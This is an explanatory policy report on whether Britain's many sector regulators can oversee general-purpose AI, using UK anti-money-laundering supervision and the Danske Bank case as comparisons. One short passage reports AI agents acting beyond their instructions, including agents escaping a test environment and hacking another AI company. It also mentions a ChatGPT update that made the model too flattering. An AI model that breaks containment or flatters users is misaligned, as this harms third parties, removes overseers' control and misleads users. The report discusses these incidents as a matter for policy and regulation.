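# Can Many Sector Regulators Oversee General-Purpose AI? Lessons from Anti-Money-Laundering Supervision

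## How money laundering and AI are supervised by sector

Anti-money-laundering (AML) supervisors check that banks, lawyers, accountants and other firms follow the rules meant to keep criminal money out of the economy. Britain has 25 of these supervisors, most of them professional associations that supervise their own members. It also divides the oversight of artificial intelligence among existing regulators, which deal with AI in their own fields, and has no general AI law or AI regulator. The government has since decided that AML supervision is too fragmented and plans to move much of it to a single regulator, which raises the question of whether AI oversight will have the same problem.

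### Why banks, lawyers and accountants have to check their clients

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Suppose a drug dealer has £300,000 in cash. He buys a takeaway with few customers and pays the cash into its bank account a few thousand pounds at a time, as if customers had spent it. An accountant prepares accounts from these inflated takings, and the business pays tax on them. Two years later the dealer buys a flat with the "profits", and a solicitor handles the purchase. If anyone asks where the money came from, he can produce bank statements, accounts and a tax record.

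The dealer needed a bank, an accountant and a solicitor, and none of them had to be crooked. The bank saw a busy till, the accountant saw healthy margins in a shop that was usually empty, and the solicitor saw a buyer with savings. The law therefore requires all three to carry out "customer due diligence", which means finding out who the client is, who really owns the business and, where the risk calls for it, where the money came from. If they suspect laundering, they must file a suspicious activity report with the National Crime Agency. Lucy Rigby, the minister responsible, calls such firms "gatekeepers" in the UK government's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025).

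Gatekeepers lose a fee when they turn a client away, so AML supervisors have to check on them. According to HM Treasury's *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Supervision Report 2024-25* (2025), supervision starts at registration, when the supervisor must at least make sure that the people running a firm have no convictions for crimes such as fraud or tax evasion. The supervisor then sorts its firms by risk and inspects them, either on site or from their paperwork. Inspections cover a firm's own risk assessment, its checks on a sample of clients and its staff training records. Some supervisors also check the quality of a firm's suspicious activity reports. If a firm falls short, the supervisor can take enforcement action, including fines.

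### Twenty-five supervisors, one set of rules

All 25 supervisors apply the same rules, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. Three of them are public bodies: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services; HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority; and the Gambling Commission. The other 22 are professional body supervisors (PBSs), the legal and accountancy bodies that supervise their own members. The 25 supervisors covered 94,891 businesses in 2024-25, and HM Treasury's figures break down as follows.

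| Supervisor | Main businesses it supervises for AML | Number, 2024-25 | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Banks, investment firms and other financial businesses; cryptoasset firms | about 16,000 | 14% |
| HMRC | Estate and letting agents, money service businesses, art dealers; accountants and company-formation agents with no other supervisor | 36,782 | 8% |
| Gambling Commission | Casinos, online and on land | 257 | 42% |
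| 22 PBSs | Accountancy businesses (34,352) and legal businesses (7,500) | 41,852 | 9% |

The last column is a poor guide to which sector is riskiest, because supervisors score risk differently. When the FCA introduced a new scoring model, the share of its firms rated low-risk fell from 30% to 1% in a year.

Thirteen of the PBSs are accountancy bodies and nine are legal ones, and the number of businesses they supervise varies widely. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales supervises 9,495. The Faculty Office of the Archbishop of Canterbury, which regulates notaries, supervises 216. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scotland's courtroom lawyers, supervises eight, and the General Council of the Bar of Northern Ireland currently supervises none. AML supervision was added to the work of bodies that already admitted and disciplined their members, so the system is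 not one that anyone would have designed from scratch.

Who supervises whom depends on profession, on membership and sometimes on geography:

- A high-street solicitor in England or Wales answers to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which supervises 5,569 businesses. A solicitor in Glasgow answers to the Law Society of Scotland, and one in Belfast to the Law Society of Northern Ireland.
- A bookkeeper who belongs to no professional body answers to HMRC, which has 16,251 accountancy businesses on its books. If she joins the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers and it takes on her supervision, her supervisor changes, though her clients, her work and her legal duties do not.
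- A bank answers to the FCA.

The takeaway owner's scheme therefore involved firms with three different supervisors, or more if he also used an agent to set up a company.

Since 2018, the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS), a unit inside the FCA, has been a meta-supervisor, overseeing the 22 PBSs while they supervise the firms. According to the FCA's *Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS)*, its remit covers only the PBSs, so HMRC and the Gambling Commission fall outside it. In October 2025 the government called the whole regime "complex and disjointed" and chose the FCA to take over the PBSs' AML work, along with HMRC's work on accountants and company-formation agents. The change needs an act of Parliament.

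### What makes an AI system general-purpose

For most of the past decade, the AI systems that regulators dealt with were each built for one task. A lender that wants to predict which borrowers will default, for example, trains a model to reproduce the known outcomes of old loans, then tests it on records held back from training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that this makes oversight easier. The test has an obvious target, it covers the lender's intended use, and others can repeat it, so a financial regulator knows what to ask for.

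General-purpose AI is built differently. Developers train a language model, for example, to predict missing words in vast amounts of text, with no particular job in mind. To do this well, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which is also useful for drafting contracts, writing software, sifting job applications and much else. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its being "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and partly by whether others can build it into many different products. There is no single task to test it on, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning instead. Wang and colleagues find the link between these scores and performance in a real job "often quite tenuous".

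The work is also split between developers, which build the model, and deployers, which use it in a product or service, such as a bank's customer helpline or a law firm's document review. There may be other companies in between. A deployer can adapt the model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what the deployer uses it for. If the bank and the law firm use the same model, one flaw can lead to bad loan advice at the bank and an invented precedent at the law firm, and the financial and legal regulators would each see a problem with only one product.

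### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The UK government set out its policy in a March 2023 white paper, reasoning that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so rules should depend on the context in which people use AI and not on the technology itself. Wang and colleagues reach much the same view, arguing that rules for a general-purpose model can target little except technical properties, such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are poor measures of the harm a given use may do.

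Under the white paper, existing regulators were to use the laws they already had to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means of contesting decisions. The BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator* quoted an early critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who welcomed the idea of regulation but saw "significant gaps". The plan placed no new legal obligation on regulators, developers or users, and Birtwistle doubted that regulators could cover AI across so many sectors without substantial investment. The government was aware of at least some of these problems. Its February 2024 reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, had separate sections on regulators' capabilities, central functions to support them, and foundation models, the usual name at the time for general-purpose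 models.

The policy works by matching a use of AI to a law. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety among the rules that already apply, and said that they also cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice about a loan, that is a matter for the FCA. If it reveals another customer's details, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also has an interest.

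Labour's 2024 manifesto promised stricter rules for developers, with "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government had brought in no such law by mid-October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it powers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly against illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests leading models before release, but *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) notes that it is not a regulator and has relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

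Ministers' language on AI regulation shifted in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had several times acted beyond their instructions that summer. In one case, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," a spokesperson said in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures announced that day were narrower. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) set out plans for responding to serious incidents with AI agents and said that the government was considering changes to a cyber security bill then before the House of Lords, including ways to identify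 and report near misses.

The underlying policy did not change. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer given for the Foreign Office on 28 September, Wood (2026) repeated that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on guardrails, including independent experts able to check how developers manage risk (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But within a week the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent checks before release as "counter-productive" (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). He argued that Britain depends on American models and should not make them harder to get. In an interview, he said dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot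 pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). As of early December 2026, a British deployer therefore answers to the regulators that cover its business, but no regulator holds the developer responsible for the model itself.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by placing separate obligations on providers of general-purpose models. The United States relies on sector laws in areas such as credit, housing and employment, and on a growing number of state and local measures.

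### Gaps, inconsistent standards and arbitrage

Dividing oversight among many bodies can cause several distinct problems. A gap is an activity or risk that no regulator has the remit, power or information to deal with. Standards are inconsistent when supervisors treat like cases differently. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a firm chooses its regulator, legal label or location to face weaker oversight.

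Inconsistent standards, arbitrage and gaps are different problems. Two firms that set up companies for clients might both fail to check who really owns those companies. If one firm's supervisor fines it £50,000 and the other's sends a letter of advice, the standards are inconsistent, even if neither firm knows of the other. If the fined firm then resigns its membership and joins the other firm's supervisory body, that is arbitrage. A gap exists if a website sells the same service in a form the rules do not mention, so that no supervisor may inspect it. Common standards would help with the two firms but not with the website.

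AML supervision is useful for studying these failures because money laundering is a single risk that crosses many sectors, while its supervisors are divided by profession. A general-purpose model similarly reaches many sectors through the products of many deployers. Britain has also supervised tens of thousands of firms for AML for years, and there are annual figures and an official verdict on how the system performed.

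The 25 AML supervisors all enforce the same Regulations, whereas the regulators that deal with AI each enforce their own statutes, which Parliament wrote for different purposes. When two AML supervisors treat similar firms differently, the rules are unlikely to be the reason, so AML is a fairly clean test of the effect of dividing supervision on its own. With AI, some differences between regulators will exist because Parliament intended them.

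## Gaps between sector regulators

A gap between regulators can have any of four causes:

- No remit: the law gives the job to nobody.
- No power: a regulator has the job but cannot do something that the job requires, such as inspecting a firm or stopping a sale.
- No detection: a regulator has the job and the powers but does not know that the activity is going on.
- Split responsibility: two or more regulators could act, and each leaves the matter to another.

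These gaps all look the same to the person harmed, because no regulator stepped in, but they need different remedies. Parliament can widen a regulator's remit or give it a new power, but neither helps a regulator that cannot see what firms are doing. When two regulators are each waiting for the other to act, someone needs to decide which goes first.

### The edges of money-laundering supervision

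The Money Laundering Regulations apply to activities, but most AML supervisors are membership bodies. A lawyer who helps clients buy and sell certain assets must follow the Regulations whatever kind of lawyer she is, but she has a supervisor only if one of the nine legal professional body supervisors (PBSs) covers her work.

Patent attorneys may fall outside all nine supervisors. They mostly draft and defend patents, but some also help clients buy and sell assets. Suppose one handles the sale of a small company's patents to an overseas buyer for £2 million. Patents are hard to value, so an inflated price could plausibly be used to move criminal money. The UK government accepted in October 2025 that an attorney doing such work might have no AML supervisor. Several associations of intellectual property lawyers had written their own guidance on the matter, but the Treasury had not approved it.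 The Treasury did not know whether any firms were in this position.

Anyone in Britain may use the title "accountant", but accountancy has no gap in supervision because HMRC is the default supervisor for those without a professional body supervisor (PBS). Lawyers have no default supervisor. Many respondents to the Treasury's consultation wanted one, partly because OPBAS could recommend removing AML supervision from a failing legal body. That body's members would then need a new supervisor, and no other body has a duty to take them.

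Even a default supervisor has to find the firms it should supervise. If an accountant is missing from HMRC's register, the accountant may be breaking the law or may belong to one of the 13 accountancy professional body supervisors (PBSs). Some respondents argued that this uncertainty makes it harder for HMRC to "police the perimeter", which means finding businesses that ought to have a supervisor but do not.

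Company-formation services raise a similar problem. A bookkeeping firm might also start setting up companies for clients without telling anyone. The rules cover the new service and the firm has a supervisor, but the supervisor knows it as a bookkeeping firm and has no reason to ask about company formation.

Some supervisors also lack powers over people they know about. Many accountancy PBSs draw their authority from their own charters and by-laws, which bind only their members. If such a body hears that a non-member is doing the same work unsupervised, it can pass the person's name to HMRC but cannot inspect or fine them.

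It is hard to tell how much escapes supervision. The Treasury asked for evidence of regulated activities at high risk of going unsupervised. It received 95 responses to the consultation and no "compelling evidence" that any regulated sector was systematically unsupervised, although it accepted that individual firms might be. Nearly half of the responses came from the accountancy and legal sectors, including the supervisors themselves, and firms hiding from supervisors do not answer consultations. But the government wanted to end the existing system, and evidence of a large unsupervised sector would have helped its case, which it had to base on inconsistency and complexity instead. The gaps in remit are probably small and at the edges of the legal profession, though nobody knows how many individual firms go undetected. The Treasury proposes that any firm covered by the rules but without a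 supervisor should register with the FCA.

### Danske Bank in Estonia

The best-known case of split responsibility is that of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, which acquired an Estonian bank in 2007 and later turned it into a branch. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion of suspicious payments from Russia and elsewhere passed through it, according to *EU watchdog probes Danske regulators as Estonia branch to shut* (Jones and Virki, 2019). That is roughly ten times Estonia's annual economic output. ERR News' *Finance authority*, which used an older estimate of €130 billion, put the flow at around $30 billion in 2013, the peak year.

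Two supervisors had authority over the branch. The Danish Financial Supervisory Authority (Danish FSA) supervised the group from Copenhagen, and its Estonian counterpart, Finantsinspektsioon, was the local supervisor in Tallinn. Both had received warnings, as the Danish FSA (2019) described in its own account of the affair.

In 2007 the Russian central bank warned the Danish FSA about some of the Estonian bank's Russian customers. The Danish FSA asked Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor, who both replied that there was no problem. The Danish FSA passed their answer on to the Estonian regulator, Finantsinspektsioon, which had inspected the bank that year, found weaknesses and ordered improvements. Finantsinspektsioon went back in 2009 and was satisfied.

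In 2012 Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon became concerned about the number of foreign customers at Danske and wrote to the Danish FSA, which again asked Danske. The Danish FSA found the first reply inadequate and asked for more, then provisionally concluded that the controls were satisfactory. A year later, after a new warning from Russia, Finantsinspektsioon wrote again. Danske referred the Danish FSA to the description it had sent the year before.

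Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian regulator, raised its concern with the Danish regulator, which took it to Danske's head office and relayed the bank's own assurance back. Finantsinspektsioon also checked some customer files in 2013 and found no significant breaches. Its two inspections in 2014 exposed serious weaknesses, and Danske closed the department at the centre of the affair over the following year.

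The supervisors then had to explain why this had taken so long. In May 2018 they still agreed, at least on paper, on how to divide supervision. Finantsinspektsioon and the Danish FSA's *Joint statement by the Estonian FSA and the Danish FSA* (2018) states that the bank's home country supervises its financial soundness and the host country supervises its AML measures. The Danish FSA had followed this division that same month, when it issued eight orders and eight reprimands over Danske's management. Its decision, *Danske Bank's management and governance in relation to the AML case*, left out compliance with AML rules on the ground that this was for the Estonian authorities to judge.

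By early 2019, the Danish and Estonian regulators were arguing in public. The Danish FSA maintained that Estonia had been responsible for AML supervision of the branch throughout and could have stopped the violations found in 2014 without Danish help. It said its own task had been to incorporate the Estonian findings into its supervision of the whole group.

In ERR News' *Estonian financial supervision authority rejects blame in Danske case*, Finantsinspektsioon answered that a bank's AML controls are part of how it is run. The home country supervises how a bank is run, including at its branches, which are not separate legal entities. The Estonians added that EU money-laundering law had not divided the task between home and host countries before June 2015. This is awkward for the Danish side because the 2018 joint statement relied on the directive that took effect in 2015, two years after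 the peak.

The two regulators even disagreed about the inspections. The Danish FSA said that it had offered several times to take part in one, and that the Estonians had not asked it to attend those of 2014. In response, Finantsinspektsioon (2019) listed letters in which it had asked for Danish comments on its plans for both inspections. The Danish FSA had replied to the first letter, thanking the Estonians and saying it hoped to see a summary of the results, but Finantsinspektsioon had no record of a reply to the second. Finantsinspektsioon also argued that the Danish FSA needed no invitation, since EU banking law allowed it to inspect the branch itself after giving notice. The Danish FSA's *Comment re. Estonia* (2019) repeated that there had been "a clear division of responsibilities".

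The Danish and Estonian supervisors were both defending themselves, and both had taken some action. Employees at Danske's Estonian branch had hidden violations from the bank's head office and from the Estonian supervisor, so a single supervisor might have missed them too. But the Danish FSA could have inspected the branch and did not, and the Estonian supervisor let five years pass between its second and third inspections. The European Banking Authority investigated both supervisors, but its board voted down a finding against them.

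### The same four gaps in AI oversight

British regulators have been fairly open about where their authority over AI ends. At least 13 have remits that touch AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 (transcript published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026): Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

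When the chair asked whether anything fell between all three, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that nothing immediately came to mind, but he gave an example later in the hearing. A fake video of a politician may be illegal content if investigators can trace it to a foreign power trying to distort British politics, and Ofcom can then hold platforms to their duties over it. If British voters made the video and broke no law, Breeze knew of no UK organisation that regulates it. Parliament deliberately left this gap when it decided not to cover content that is legal but harmful to adults. The EU has rules on disinformation, and Breeze said that some international companies were acting because of them.

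Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had described much larger gaps at an earlier hearing, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that Britain had no regulators for AI in employment, recruitment, benefits or tax administration, and that education regulators had no explicit responsibility for technology in schools. This is true of specialist regulators but overlooks general ones. The ICO can act wherever a system processes personal data, and the EHRC enforces equality law against employers and service providers. A company whose CV-sifting software marks down women could therefore face enforcement action from the EHRC. But recruitment has no regulator that knows the industry and routinely visits its firms, as the FCA does with banks.

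Gaps in the regulators' powers are easier to establish. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which need approval before they go on sale, and asked whether any of the three regulators could refuse approval to a new AI product, which none could. The law requires organisations to consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO has no veto. The EHRC is further limited because the Human Rights Act binds public bodies and not private companies. William Malcolm of the ICO, however, thought his office had the powers it needed over personal data, and it was about to gain the power to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. All of these powers apply mainly to the use of a system and are much less effective against its developer.

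Gaps in supervision are probably harder to detect for AI than for AML. An accountant who escapes AML supervision has usually broken a duty to register, so supervisors can look for accountants who are missing from the register. Most businesses that adopt an AI tool have no such duty. The people affected may not know that a business used AI. Someone who applies for 40 jobs and hears nothing can't tell whether a person or a program rejected her, so she has little basis for a complaint.

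Even a person who knows that software is to blame can struggle to challenge it. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He struggled to find any way to contest this without going to court, which he could afford only because the EHRC supported him. The EHRC cannot support many people in this way. Its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35% cut over ten years.

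She also pointed to HMRC's use of AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the claimant had not left for good. Some might have flown out and returned over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, where the data did not pick them up, and others had never taken their flight. Stephenson gave this as an example of an area less regulated than healthcare, where the EHRC can work with established health regulators.

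The hearing gave weaker evidence of split responsibility. Lord Murray of Blidworth asked which of the three regulators was best placed to deal with biased training data. Stephenson described what the EHRC could do about bias and Malcolm described what the ICO could do, but neither named a lead. Alex Sobel, an MP on the committee, asked about AI agents and about who regulated systems said to read people's emotions. Malcolm, who was short of time, replied only about agents. These exchanges are limited evidence of a gap, because two regulators that can act on bias may both do so, and no witness described a case that one had dropped because it expected another to act. However, the Danish and Estonian supervisors had also thought that the division between them was clear.

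### Grok and the Online Safety Act

At the time of the hearing, Ofcom was investigating the social network X over the use of Grok, an AI chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people. The case shows how much can depend on the product around an AI model.

Ofcom's powers come from the Online Safety Act. Breeze explained that before Ofcom can act, it has to ask whether the Act covers that type of service and whether the content is illegal or harmful to children. The Act covers platforms where users share content, search services and providers of pornography. X is plainly a platform where users share content. AI chatbots and image generators are not listed in their own right, and Breeze said they did not fall "squarely" within Ofcom's remit.

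Ofcom could therefore investigate X as the platform where Grok's images were circulating, and it did so partly to determine whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy. If someone had made the same image in a separate app with no way of sharing it, Ofcom would have had a much weaker claim to act, even though the woman would have been just as recognisable.

The ICO had a separate basis for acting, because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data whichever app produces it. It was working directly with Ofcom on the case. The two regulators share an office and belong to the same coordination forum, and there was no sign that either was leaving Grok to the other.

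Ministers could extend regulation to more such services by using their new powers over illegal AI-generated content under the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

### One chatbot, three kinds of advice

A general chatbot can do work normally done by several professions. Suppose a woman in Leeds has hurt her back at work, and a chatbot gives her bad advice on three questions: whether she can double her painkillers, whether she should accept her employer's offer of £40,000 in compensation, and where to invest the money if she does.

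The obvious regulator for the answer about painkillers is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot offered as an assistant for everyday questions will usually fall outside the definition, which gives its maker a reason to describe it carefully. A doctor who gave the same answer would be accountable to the General Medical Council.

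No regulator is clearly responsible for the chatbot's answer about the compensation offer. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Ordinary legal advice is not on the list, so anyone may give it, and no legal regulator oversees the chatbot's answer. If a solicitor had told her the same thing, she could have reported him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

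She is in the strongest position on the £40,000, where the FCA may have a role. A business generally needs the FCA's authorisation to recommend a particular investment to a particular person, but not to give general information about saving. Much would therefore depend on what the chatbot told her. "Shares tend to beat cash over long periods" is general information, while advice to put all £40,000 into one named fund looks much more like a recommendation. The FCA would also have to show that the company behind the chatbot was carrying on a regulated business, which is less clear for a general assistant than for an app marketed as a financial adviser.

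Economy-wide regulators fill some of the gaps. The Competition and Markets Authority can act if the company made misleading claims about its product. The ICO can look into what happened to the medical details the user typed in. It also has an interest when a chatbot produces false information about a real person. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a Norwegian man who had taken legal action after a language model described him as the murderer of two of his own children. But wrong advice about a dose of painkillers is not a data protection matter merely because it came from a computer.

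Britain's approach depends on the deployer already belonging to a regulated sector. If a clinic, a law firm and a bank each put the same model into their own services, a regulator would be responsible for each service's answers. When people use a general chatbot directly, there is often no deployer from a regulated sector.

### The Joint Committee's case for a single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee described the law on AI as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, and the committee concluded that this leaves people without redress. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to deployers, which often have less money and are less able to prevent the harm.

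It wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. A summary of the findings, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also calls for a single independent AI regulator. The new body would monitor harms, take complaints from the public, set codes of practice and penalise companies that break the rules. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations, including these:

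- a requirement for prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- due diligence by everyone in the supply chain for high-risk systems, including developers
- a duty to tell people when AI with significant effects on them is in use, and to explain what it is for
- bans on some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, and on very powerful systems that risk widespread harm, including any able to escape human control.

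Prior approval would create a power that none of the three regulators at the February hearing has. The duty to disclose would help with detection, since the job applicant would at least learn that software had rejected her. Due diligence would produce records that a regulator could request. With a single place to complain, people would not have to work out which of 13 or more regulators to approach, although someone would still have to decide which regulator acts.

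A new regulator would do less to close gaps in remit. Lawful disinformation has no regulator because Parliament did not want one, and that would remain so unless Parliament changed its mind. The same is true of the chatbot's legal advice. The new body could help only if its founding law covered harm from such advice. The committee is concerned with harm to human rights, which may not include a poor compensation settlement.

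The regulators were less keen on the idea. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first, including for joint work. Breeze could see a place for a coordinating body if it delegated matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Regulators have an interest in protecting their remits, but their point about funding has some force, because new powers are of limited use to a regulator that cannot afford to use its existing ones.

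The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, posted the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which the signatories told the prime minister that they had not yet seen one.

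## Who oversees the general-purpose model itself

Sector regulators lack authority over developers. This matters most when the fault is in the model, because the businesses these regulators oversee did not cause the fault and usually cannot fix it.

### One model in many products

Most deployers never hold a copy of the model they use. When a customer types a question into a bank's helpline, the bank's software adds its own instructions and sends the text to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, where the model generates an answer. Clinics, schools and law firms may use the same model in the same way, so a new version can change the answers for all of them on the same day.

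Developers often let business customers stay on an older version of a model for some months while the customers test the new one. A large bank might run a thousand sample questions through the new version before switching. A primary school is unlikely to do this, and may have bought its software from a small company that chooses the version for it.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can later publish a better version but has no control over copies on other people's machines. Deployers who run their own copies therefore cannot be surprised by an update, but they may also never receive a correction.

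Faults in a shared model are also hard for any one organisation to spot. Suppose an update causes the model to drop an important condition from one summary in 500. A clinic that summarises 40 letters a day would get a faulty summary about every two and a half weeks, which would look like an ordinary slip. A thousand such clinics would together get 80 a day.

### A single update in a clinic, a bank and a school

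A developer might train its model to give shorter answers because users complained about long ones. The new version might do better on most tests but tend to leave out caveats.

A clinic uses the model to summarise hospital letters. One letter tells the doctor to stop a patient's new tablets if a kidney test comes back abnormal, but the summary gives only the drug and the dose. A bank's helpline tells a customer that she can pause her loan payments for three months, but not that interest will keep building up. A deputy head uses the model to condense teachers' weekly notes on pupils. One teacher has written that a boy's attendance is good but that he twice arrived hungry and did not want to go home, and the summary mentions only his attendance.

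| | Clinic | Bank | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may learn of it | The doctor; the medicines regulator (MHRA), if the product is a medical device and its maker reports a serious incident | The bank, from complaints or its own checks; the FCA, if the bank reports it | A teacher who compares the summary with the notes |
| Who can demand evidence | The MHRA, from the maker of a medical device; the Care Quality Commission, from the clinic | The FCA, from the bank | Ofsted, from the school when it inspects |
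| Who can order a fix | The MHRA can take a device off the market; the Care Quality Commission can restrict what the clinic does | The FCA can make the bank stop using the tool | No regulator of software in schools |

The ICO could act in all three cases, because the law requires personal data to be accurate. It can demand information from an organisation that handles personal data on another's behalf, which may include the developer. But someone would first have to suspect that the omissions were a data protection matter. Even then, the ICO would judge how the companies handled people's data, which is only part of whether the model was fit for the job.

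The developer has the most useful evidence: what it changed, how the old and new versions compared in tests, and whether other customers have complained. The FCA's rules require banks to secure rights of access, for themselves and the regulator, in contracts for important outsourced services. A bank may be able to negotiate these rights with a developer, but a school generally accepts the standard terms. Even a regulator that gets the evidence can only order the deployers it oversees to stop using the model, and cannot order the developer to withdraw the update for everyone.

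The developer may well withdraw it voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, and began reversing it within days, after users complained. But flattery is easy to notice, and ChatGPT's users were talking to the model directly. The patient, the borrower and the boy in these examples would not know what the model had left out.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

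The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has examined this problem by looking at AI developers. Its inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November.

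The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the voluntary cooperation on which the AI Security Institute relies does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Better coordination among sector regulators could partly close four of them:

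- **Definitions of acceptable harm.** Regulators could agree on how many errors to tolerate in a given use, such as summarising a patient's letters. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept from the models themselves.
- **Independent verification of safety claims.** Regulators could expect deployers to choose models that an outside body has tested. If hospitals, banks and schools all asked for the same test, developers would have a commercial reason to take it.
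- **Incident reporting.** Regulators could pool the reports they receive from deployers, and the three complaints about missing qualifications might then be recognised as one fault. A duty on developers to report would need legislation.
- **Liability and redress.** A shared complaints service could send people to the right regulator, but only Parliament can move liability from deployers to developers.

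The other six need powers that sector regulators do not have over developers:

- access to models by right
- controls on how developers train models, contain them and use them internally
- evidence of safety before release
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment across all sectors
- safeguards for releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights
- stronger protection for whistleblowers.

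British whistleblowing law protects workers who take certain concerns to an official body responsible for the subject, so a bank employee can go to the FCA. An employee worried about what a model did during training has no equivalent body to go to, because no regulator is responsible for training.

Most of the ten gaps would therefore remain even if Britain's regulators shared everything they knew. In AML supervision, by contrast, the law already covers the firms that matter, and the main question is who should check on them.

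The committee thinks no single measure would be enough and suggests that Britain may need five together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also acknowledges that any British law would face a difficulty because companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models. Parliament can set conditions for supplying a model in Britain, but it would find it much harder to control what happens in a laboratory in San Francisco before the model is offered here. This is presumably part of the reason for the convention. The committee is seeking evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure one.

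### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The government accepts part of the committee's argument. Narayan told Parliament in October that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. A week later, the government went ahead with the change it had been considering to the cyber security bill.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the cyber rules for essential services, such as energy, and extends them to more of the companies that supply those services. The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers will set out the details later in secondary legislation (regulations made under an act), after consulting industry.

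Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could come within the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith opposes the clause and objects that the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny, so this may be the widest reading. But the two accounts are compatible, because ministers can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. How far the power reaches will depend on the regulations.

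The clause was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if the bill passes, developers will not know what they must do until the regulations are made.

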